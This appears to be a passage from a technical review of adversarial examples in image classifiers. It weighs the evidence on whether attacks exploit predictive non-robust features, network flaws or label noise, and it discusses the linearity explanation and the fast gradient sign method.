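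The test on unaltered photographs is essential because a network could fit the whole relabelled set, and classify new images perturbed in the same way, without learning anything about cats. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can sort perturbations by their target label even when the attacked network is untrained, with two layers of random weights. In its experiments, a linear classifier trained on the perturbations of training images also sorted the perturbations of test images.

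### Robust features in the random set

The second step of the argument is open to challenge. In the random set, the visible content is unrelated to the label before the attack, but the attack may itself create a slight relation. Engstrom and colleagues give an example with one robust feature, which equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. If the label "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, random labels make the average product of feature and label zero. The attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, which raises the average product to 0.1. A dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog, at −0.9, but is slightly more cat-like than a dog labelled "dog", at −1.1. A network could learn the right rule from this difference, without any non-robust feature.

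Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy could come from robust features that leak into the mislabelled training set. Goh trained a linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. These features are provably robust within a Euclidean budget of 0.25. After training on the random set, the new classifier labelled 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. The true leakage could be larger, because a deep network can use robust features that a linear one can't. Training on the random set that Ilyas and colleagues made with an adversarially trained network gave 25.2% accuracy, probably also because of leakage.

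The fixed-rule set removes this problem. In the example with one feature, swapping the labels of cats and dogs makes the average product −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. The robust feature still strongly indicates the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do worse than guessing. Goh's classifier did, scoring 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule set. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. The fixed-rule figures are therefore much better evidence than the higher figures from the random set.

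### Copying the first network

Another objection is that the new network does learn something true of cats, but by copying the old network. In distillation, a new network trains on an old network's outputs until it behaves similarly. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that training on the relabelled sets is an indirect form of distillation and that it does not require perturbations.

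Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached a test accuracy of 63.1%. Wallace then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these unaltered but mislabelled images classified 49.7% of test images correctly.

In another version of the experiment, a network that had been trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures then correctly classified 91% of real handwritten digits.

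Wallace also built a case with no useful features, using 32 random points in a square with random labels. A small network memorised them, and a second network, trained only on adversarial versions with the wrong labels, classified 23 of the original 32 correctly. Guessing would get about 16 right. But the first network had memorised these same points, so the result shows that perturbations can pass memorised labels to a second network. With random labels, no network could do better than chance on new points, whereas the networks of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on photographs that neither network had trained on.

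Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights, because the experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures. They say that if it is copying the old network's features, that is their own hypothesis, since a copy of a network that relied on useless features would do badly on new photographs. They find the same process in Wallace's experiment. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network can learn from that mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

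They also deny that a new network will copy the old one just because its training labels match the old network's answers. Nakkiran built adversarial images whose labels match in this way, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about real photographs.

The labels in Wallace's set came from the old network, whereas those in the relabelled sets came from a random draw or a fixed rule. In the relabelled sets, the old network could therefore influence the new one only through the perturbations, so the copying objection doesn't undermine the conclusion that the perturbations contain useful information.

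It is harder to say how much of the attack's success depends on that information. An attack could work mainly by exploiting a sensitivity that is useless for classification, while also adding a little useful signal. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a faint trace would have influenced the new network less than the visible content of the fixed-rule set did, whereas the network relied more on the perturbations, by 43.7% to 16.2%. This is suggestive, but how easily one network learns from a signal does not directly measure how much that signal helped to fool another.

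*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric explanation that does not rely on the distinction between robust and non-robust features. It describes the boundary between cats and guacamole, for example, as a sheet that passes just below every cat image and just above every guacamole image. An attack moves each image a short way through the sheet, and the image takes the label of the side where it lands. A second network that fits these shifted images may end up with a similar sheet, which leaves the original images on their correct sides. This explains the result well for the training images. For test images, the two sheets must also bend the same way around images that neither network was trained on, so the direction of an attack must still depend on something that the images of a class have in common.

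### Why learning from perturbations works

A mathematical theory of these experiments came five years later. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assumed that the training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are nearly perpendicular to one another and that training continues indefinitely. Under these conditions the network classifies a new image $z$ by the sign of

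$$f(z)=\sum_{n}\lambda_n\,y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where $y_n$ is the label of $x_n$, $\lambda_n$ is a positive weight and $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ is the inner product, a measure of how similar the two images are. Each training image votes for its own label in proportion to its similarity to $z$.

The best attack on this classifier follows its gradient, $\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$. The perturbation may therefore look like noise, but it is a weighted sum of all the training images, with those of one class added and those of the other subtracted.

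The second network works in the same way, except that its training images are the perturbed ones and their labels are the targets $t_n$. The sign of its answer is that of

$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n\,t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are the second network's weights. The first term comes from the visible content with its wrong labels, and the second from the perturbations. Each target label enters the second term twice, once as the direction of the attack and once as the training label. Since $t_n^2=1$, the signs cancel and every perturbation contributes in the same direction, which reproduces the first network's answer.

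With random targets, the votes in the first term have random signs and largely cancel out. For a test image that is slightly similar to many training images, the second term outgrows the first by a factor of about √N, so with enough images the two networks agree. But if a test image closely resembles one training image, that training image's wrong label can still determine the prediction.

The theory explains less about the fixed-rule set, which matters more to the dispute. Swapping the two labels makes all the visible votes point the wrong way, and both terms then grow at the same rate. Kumano and colleagues handle this case by also assuming that ordinary networks concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to the point in dispute. They also say they do not consider whether the features in a perturbation are robust.

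Another limitation is that near-perpendicular images require a perturbation budget smaller than usual by a factor of about √N. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed this restriction and allowed any data distribution, any budget and an ordinary one-step gradient attack. Their result requires a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training. A perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a small remainder. The two networks give the same answer for an image if simplified versions of both agree on it and neither is close to undecided. The theorem does not guarantee that real images meet these conditions.

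In both papers, the second network's predictions match the first's, which is the copying Wallace describes. If the first network is accurate on new photographs, the second will be too, and so will have learned useful features. At least in these simple networks, then, the second network can both copy the first and learn useful features.

### Other datasets and attacks

Repeat experiments have reproduced the basic finding. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* rebuilt both relabelled sets for CIFAR-10, and networks trained on either set again classified ordinary test images well above chance. In their first paper, Kumano and colleagues used Euclidean attacks and a different architecture, and obtained test accuracies of 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with the fixed rule. Attacks that changed only a few pixels gave 54.9% and 16.8%.

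The fixed-rule result is less reliable on simpler images. For handwritten digits, Euclidean attacks gave 92.9% accuracy with random targets and 38.4% with the fixed rule. Max-norm attacks gave 89.1% and 10.3%, the latter no better than guessing. When the attack could change only a few pixels of each digit, the fixed rule gave 0.71%, which means the network had learned to give the visible digits the wrong labels. Whether a network relies more on the perturbation or the visible content therefore depends on the images and the kind of attack.

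Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure noise, so that no visible content could help the network. On artificial data with 10,000 dimensions, a network trained only on perturbed noise classified the original data with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for a network trained on plain noise. On real datasets, using Euclidean attacks, accuracy was 27.9% for handwritten digits and 30.2% for pictures of clothing, but only 10.2% for CIFAR-10, which is chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from photographs for a network to carry over what it learns.

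Mouton and colleagues extended the random-target experiment to five collections of medical images, using a max-norm budget of 4/255. Balanced accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. On degraded test images, the accuracy of most of these networks fell to slightly above chance. Mouton and colleagues did not run the fixed-rule version, so some of the accuracy on clean images may come from leaked robust features.

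### Learnability and transfer

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the idea that adversarial examples transfer because networks learn the same useful features. They made a fixed-rule set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. An architecture that learns well from this set is presumably good at picking up the features that the ResNet-50 uses. It should then pick up the same features when trained on ordinary images, and so be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

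As predicted, architectures that scored higher on ordinary test images after training on the relabelled set were also more vulnerable to transferred attacks after training on the original images. This held whether any wrong answer from the second network counted as a success or only the attacker's chosen answer did. Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful, and found that they fell on the same trend line.

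Five architectures are a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both figures. But a shared defect unrelated to the data would not help a network recognise unaltered photographs. The experiment therefore supports the view that some transfer comes from useful features, but it does not show that all of it does.

### What the researchers did not claim

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is broader than the paper's argument, since Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs and that the dataset is not their only cause.

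"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" accepts earlier proofs that a network can be vulnerable because it has too few training images or because its inputs have very many dimensions. It claims only that fixing such faults would not be enough to remove the vulnerability.

The robustified set also shows only that the dataset must play some part in a network's robustness, since changing nothing but the images can make the network more robust.

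## Evidence against the non-robust feature account

Critics of this account mostly accept that ordinary attacks add predictive patterns to an image. One objection is that other adversarial examples contain no such pattern, so those examples result from flaws in the network. A second objection is that the patterns help only networks trained on labels, so they hardly count as features.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

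Photographs of aeroplanes usually have a blue background, so an attack that follows the gradient from "dog" to "aeroplane" will probably tint the picture slightly blue. The tint is real evidence of an aeroplane. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without such evidence, and used other networks to filter it out.

The target was a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran trained ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the target network's loss on the wrong label. The new attack lowers

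$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $f$ is the target network, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are the others, $x$ is the image, $t$ the wrong label and $y$ the correct one. The first term pushes the target network towards "aeroplane", and the second keeps the other ten at "dog". A blue tint would raise the second term, because all ten networks associate blue with aeroplanes. The attack therefore has to find a sensitivity that only the target network has.

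Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack, counting a success only when it predicted the attacker's chosen label. Nakkiran also used both kinds of perturbation to make training sets relabelled by a fixed rule, and trained new networks on them. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 in the max norm and 2.5 in the Euclidean norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

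| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Retrained network: matches true labels | Retrained network: matches shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Max norm, filtered | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean, filtered | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The filtered perturbations fool the network they target almost as often as ordinary ones do, but almost never fool another network. A network trained on the filtered images learns to give the visible objects the wrong labels and learns almost nothing about real photographs.

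The 2.5% result does not by itself prove that the perturbations contain no evidence of the target class, because the visible content in the fixed-rule set biases the new network towards the wrong answer. The second term of the attack may also add some evidence of the original class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a cleaner test with random targets, where the visible content does not favour any label. A network trained on filtered images scored 11.3% on ordinary test images, about the same as guessing, while one trained on images with ordinary perturbations scored 62.0%.

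Engstrom and colleagues accept that these adversarial examples are bugs, and that such bugs exist alongside adversarial examples that come from useful features. They take the failure to transfer as support for their explanation of transfer, which seems right. Filtering out whatever the ten networks had in common meant that the perturbations no longer fooled other networks and that a new network trained on them no longer learned anything about real photographs. If the common part had been a defect unrelated to the classes, removing it would have stopped the transfer but should not have affected what a new network could learn.

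Their argument that networks rely more on ordinary perturbations than on the visible content is weaker. In Nakkiran's max-norm replication, the network relied more on the visible content, with 40.4% of its answers matching the shifted labels and 23.7% matching the true ones.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also designed a task whose data should have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and starts as all black (−1) or all white (+1). Random noise then shifts each pixel value by up to 0.1, and a tenth of the images are given the wrong label. A simple linear rule can separate the black images from the white ones even when an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9.

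Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing the pixel values by 0.01, little more than one brightness level, was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

The network learns the robust rule early, since stopping after one pass through the data gives a robust classifier. It loses robustness when it goes on to fit the wrong labels. A white square labelled "black" differs from the other white squares only in its random pixel noise, so the network can fit that label only by becoming extremely sensitive to the noise. Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks stay robust on this task without label noise or overfitting. They count this as more evidence that the dataset matters, but here the vulnerability comes from errors in the labels, not from a predictive pattern.

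### Mislabelled images as a cause

Real datasets also contain wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives examples from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and uses simple models and experiments to show that memorising such labels can make a network vulnerable while its test accuracy stays high. Adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the mislabelled training images. They also misclassified some unusual images with correct labels, apparently because they could not distinguish a rare kind of dog from a cat labelled "dog".

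The mathematical idea appeared earlier, in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), which analyses rules that fit every training label exactly. Such a rule can approach the best possible accuracy and still be wrong in a small region around each mislabelled point. As the training set grows, every part of the data, however small, comes to contain such regions.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, calculated how many training images this argument needs. Take a region that contains a fraction $\mu$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. Suppose that each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and that the number of training images $m$ satisfies

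$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels is vulnerable to an attacker with budget $\rho$ on at least a fraction $\mu/4$ of the data. The proof covers much of the region with well-filled balls. With this many training images, each ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one, and every other image in the ball is within $\rho$ of it.

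The required number of images is far too large to explain what happens in practice. For MNIST with a max-norm budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate more than $10^{784}$ images, but networks trained on 50,000 already show the effect. They also construct a distribution on which a classifier can fit an exponentially large noisy training set and remain robust, so a better proof would not close the gap. The squares show the same gap. Each has 3,072 random pixel values, and two white squares nearly always differ by almost 0.2 in at least one of them, so no mislabelled square lies within 0.01 of a test image. The way the network fits the wrong labels must therefore make it sensitive even far from the images it memorised.

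Label noise is a proven cause of adversarial examples, but probably not the main one on standard datasets. In experiments, mistakes by human labellers did less harm than random errors at the same rate. Label noise also would not explain why a network trained on relabelled images can recognise real photographs.

### How common the bugs are

Nakkiran designed the attack to find bugs, so its success is weak evidence of how often ordinary attacks use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measured this on CIFAR-10 with its retrained-copies test, where a score near 0 indicates a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, for max-norm budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. It also includes a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

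| Budget | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: share of bugs | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation budget exploit bugs, but almost none do at 8/255, the usual budget in research. The researchers conclude that exploiting bugs often takes smaller perturbations than exploiting features, and that gradient attacks tend to exploit features once the budget is large enough.

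The attacks could have used bugs more often than these shares show. At 3/255 the attack succeeded through bugs on more than a third of all test images. An attack at 8/255 could still use those bugs, but with its larger limit it also changes features that the copies share, so the test no longer counts the attack as a bug. Removing every non-robust feature from the data might therefore leave many of these images vulnerable.

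Training with SAM removed more than half of the bugs at the smaller budgets, but it didn't make the features harder to change. The average max-norm perturbation needed to alter them was 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence for Engstrom and colleagues' claim that fixing bugs is not enough to make a network robust.

In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for useless features in a different task, distinguishing drones from everything else. They made relabelled sets with random targets and a max-norm budget of 0.5, and networks trained on these sets did no better than chance on the original test images. They concluded that networks sometimes learn features that are both fragile and useless. But a budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn any picture uniform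 grey, and their results improved as they reduced it, so the experiment is weak evidence about small perturbations.

### Learning without labels

The second objection starts from backdoors, which are marks that an attacker adds to the training images of one class. A small coloured square in the corner of every cat picture would predict the label perfectly, but nobody would call it a feature of cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* therefore proposes that a real feature should be useful under several ways of learning. Besides supervised learning, which uses labels, its researchers tested three methods that do not:

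- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, such as different crops, and different outputs for different pictures.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in from the rest.
- Diffusion adds random noise to a picture and trains a network to remove it.

The researchers made a robust set the same way Ilyas and colleagues made their robustified set. For the non-robust set, they changed each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 to move its features, as computed by an ordinary supervised network, towards those of another training image. They then gave the changed image the other image's label. They trained networks on each set with all four methods. For networks trained without labels, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs, using the same set's labels, and tested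 it on ordinary images.

They then divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original training images. A relative usefulness of 1 means the features in the set are as useful as the full images. The overall score is the lowest of the four, so features score well only if they work for every method.

| Dataset | Robust features, worst case | Non-robust features, worst case |
|---|---|---|
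| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion. The reported score for contrastive learning is 0.074, which is below the paper's stated worst case of 0.134, so one of these two figures must be wrong. The difference from the robust features is large either way. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

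### Whether the test is fair

The design of the comparison favours robust features. In the robust set, what a person sees in a picture matches its label. In the non-robust set, a picture may clearly show a ship but have a faint dog pattern added and the label "dog". A supervised network can learn from the labels that the pattern matters and the ship doesn't, but a method without labels can't. To fill in a hidden patch or remove noise, it mainly needs to represent the ship. The linear classifier can then do little with that representation, because ships have every label in this set. A low score may therefore mean that the method did not represent the pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label well.

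The scores are still above zero. A contrastive network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached about 78.5% accuracy, so its relative usefulness of 0.433 for non-robust features corresponds to about 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the set, as they do with random targets.

It also matters that the non-robust features came from a supervised network. An attack on that network can only bring out patterns it has learned to use, so unsurprisingly other supervised networks use them best. The researchers checked this by taking non-robust features from networks trained without labels. In the version shown here, they started from random noise, which also removes the problem of the visible ship. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10.

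| Features taken from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

This is better evidence for the researchers' view than their main experiment. Each method learned most from its own features, and a supervised network, which had the labels, learned little from any of them. But even the masked-image and diffusion networks learned rather little from their own features, which left less to transfer to other networks, and the contrastive network did nearly as well as the masked-image network on the masked-image features.

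Under the original definition, a feature only has to correlate with the label. A pattern can do that in new photographs even if just one training method picks it up, so failing the stricter test does not make it a bug. Unlike the coloured square, the patterns in the relabelled sets still predict the label in untouched photographs. The results do suggest that non-robust features are much narrower than robust ones, and that which of them a network uses depends heavily on how it learned.

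### Transfer between training methods

If non-robust features are specific to one training method, adversarial examples should transfer poorly to networks trained by another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports this pattern on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 4/255. Adversarial images transferred well between three architectures all trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

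The attack's objective also mattered. Attacks on the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while attacks on the ordinary classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. But when the researchers removed the special components of the contrastive loss and just pushed the network's output away from its original value, accuracy fell to 33.2%. They accept that the difference between methods is not absolute.

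Later attacks have transferred more easily. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, trained a network to produce perturbations that disrupt the internal features of models trained without labels. Perturbations made with a masked-image model fooled a ResNet-50 on 78.1% of ImageNet pictures and a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 94.4%. With a contrastive model, the rates were 57.6% and 86.5%. Rates were lower on some newer architectures, falling to 21.3% on one.

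So the weaknesses of networks trained in different ways overlap. But this test allowed perturbations of up to 10/255 in the max norm, two and a half times the limit in the earlier tests, and counted any wrong answer as a success. A perturbation could therefore succeed by hiding evidence of the right class, without adding evidence of another.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that used features designed by hand rather than learned by a network. These classifiers received only a count of the edge directions in each small block of the image. Perturbations made for a VGG-16 reduced their accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. This suggests that some of what an attack changes is ordinary edge information, available to very different systems. The tests used altered copies of the classifiers' own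 training images, so part of the drop may come from altering images they had memorised.

In every test of the classical, non-neural classifiers, a one-step attack did more damage than the usual attack with many small steps, which is normally stronger against neural networks. The researchers suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the attacked network. That would be consistent with attacks that exploit both predictive features in the data and flaws in the network.

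*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied networks that detect faked images and found a strong link between transfer and shared pretraining, the general training a network gets before it learns its specific task. For one kind of attack, a shared architecture mattered more. Whether two networks share a weakness therefore depends partly on the kind of attack used.

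### Fragile parts of robust patterns

Non-robust features look like noise when an attack adds them to a picture, which partly explains the appeal of the argument that they are not real. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes instead that many of them respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Such a feature would be easy to disturb and look meaningless alone, but it would be clearly connected to cats.

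To test this, the researchers trained networks on datasets relabelled by a fixed rule, so that robust features counted as evidence against the correct class. They then tested the networks on robustified images, which should contain only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were separate, the networks should have scored below chance. On nine classes of ImageNet animals, they scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where guessing gives 11.1%. On CIFAR-10, they scored only 11.1% to 14.3%, where guessing gives 10%. These results suggest that the two kinds of features are not separate, but later work indicates that robustified images keep some separate non-robust features, which could also have raised the scores.

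A different experiment supports the idea that fine detail depends on its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues took photographs that their adversarially trained network classified correctly and their ordinary one got wrong, and combined the fine detail of each with the coarse structure of another picture. The new picture received the old wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, hardly more than chance with 1,000 classes. When they put the detail back into its original picture, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. The receiving pictures were hard to push to a wrong label, because both networks had classified them correctly. But the result still counts against the idea that a non-robust feature indicates "cat" wherever it appears.

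### The robustified set under stronger attacks

The robustified set was the other main support for the feature account, because standard training on it seemed to give a fairly robust network. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) tested this claim with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which don't use gradients. It used an adversarially trained network to rebuild CIFAR-10, then trained several ordinary networks on the result. With a max-norm budget of 8/255, a simple convolutional network classified 52.9% of images correctly under a 20-step gradient attack and 0.0% under AutoAttack. After adversarial training, the same architecture classified 26.2% correctly under AutoAttack.

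The networks appeared robust only because gradient attacks failed on them. They had become so confident about the images they classified correctly that the gradient there was nearly zero, which left these attacks with no useful direction in which to change the image. The networks were still vulnerable to other attacks.

The measured robustness depends on the norm, budget and training details. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* points out that the networks in these tests were trained without data augmentation, the usual random flips and crops. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, its own supervised network kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with augmentation, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues originally reported, and 8.2% without it. In the max norm, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 12.4%.

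The benefit almost disappeared with other training methods. On a dataset rebuilt with a network robust in the max norm, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 3.5% after supervised learning, 2.7% after masked image modelling and 0.2% after contrastive learning. The researchers infer that data are not the only source of vulnerability and that the network itself also needs protection.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives a different reason for the failure. Its network trained on the robustified set had apparently gone back to using non-robust features. Under attacks with a max norm of 3/255, it classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%. If unprotected bugs had caused the failure, the successful attacks should have scored near zero on the retrained-copies test,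 but at 8/255 only 9.6% scored below 0.1.

The researchers found further support for this result when they used this network as the filter for a new rebuilt set. The pictures looked much more like those made with an ordinary network than those made with an adversarially trained one. They explain this by proposing that robust features are partly built from fragile ones. For example, a picture that preserves a cat's face also preserves the whiskers, and a network trained on it in the standard way can rely on the whiskers alone.

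## Linearity and high-dimensional geometry

Experiments on relabelled images show what a perturbation can contain, but they do not explain how such a small change can outweigh everything else in a picture. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier argued that networks respond nearly linearly to their inputs, so tiny changes to very many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Others have argued that high dimension alone puts misclassified images close to almost every image, whatever the classifier.

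### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, $w^{\top}x$, so a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^{\top}\eta$. Under a max-norm budget of ε, the best attack moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon\, n\, m,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The max norm of the perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with $n$.

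A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has $n = 150{,}528$ inputs. Suppose the average weight has a size of $m = 0.01$ and the attacker may change each value by one brightness level, or $\varepsilon = 1/255$ on the 0-to-1 scale. The attack then moves the score by $\varepsilon mn$, or about 5.9. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel out, and the score would typically move by $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015 if the weights are all the same size. The attack therefore moves the score $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388, times as far as random noise of the same strength.

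Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can treat its gradient as a set of weights and use the same trick:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

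This is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the full budget in a single step. It is the best possible max-norm attack on a linear classifier with two classes. It only approximates the best attack on a deep network, so its success is evidence that the network is close to linear.

A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% under this attack, with a max-norm budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same budget to attack three networks trained on all ten digits. The first, a softmax classifier, is linear apart from a final step that turns scores into probabilities. The second, a maxout network, is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted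 sums. The third uses radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond only to inputs near a stored point and are far from linear.

| Network | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF | 55.4% | 1.2% |

They also tracked the maxout network's scores while moving a digit further along the attack direction. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, whereas Szegedy's team had suggested that they might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through image space.

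### Transfer and less linear units

Broad adversarial regions help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A perturbation made for one network can fool a second if it is large enough and points partly in the direction of the second network's gradient. Different networks also often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data.

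They tested this on digits altered to fool the maxout network. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network was also wrong, it did so 54.3% of the time, far above the 11% expected from picking a wrong label at random. The RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier about as often as with the maxout network, which they took as a sign that it too behaves partly like a linear model. They did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake.

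Averaging several networks gave little protection. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack targeted all of them, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. If the errors came from quirks of individual networks, averaging should have removed most of them, so this result favours a shared cause.

The researchers concluded that less linear units resist attack, but the evidence for this is modest. The RBF network still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, although its confidence in those answers was very low, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and the researchers could not train deeper networks with enough of this kind of nonlinearity to resist attack and still fit the training data well.

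### How linear trained networks are

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the premise directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line between two images, it is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, which starts a new piece. Their algorithm finds every such point, so they could count the pieces between an image and its adversarial version.

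If the network were linear in that region, there would be only one piece, but they found many. In one set of tests on ordinary networks, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction. Since neighbouring pieces might have almost the same slope, they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that adversarial directions are unusually nonlinear and that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

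This refutes exact linearity, but the attack works as long as the gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction, and an error of 250% does not rule that out. If the error is relative to the starting gradient, a gradient that grew to 3.5 times its original size without changing direction would produce it. That growth would also make the attack stronger than the linear estimate.

Other measurements suggest that the starting gradient predicts much of a network's vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with various defences at various strengths. How often an attack succeeded depended almost entirely on the average size of the network's gradient, whatever the defence. Penalising large gradients during training also protected against multi-step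 attacks about as well as adversarial training did. However, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, little more than one brightness level, and a straight-line estimate is more accurate over a short distance.

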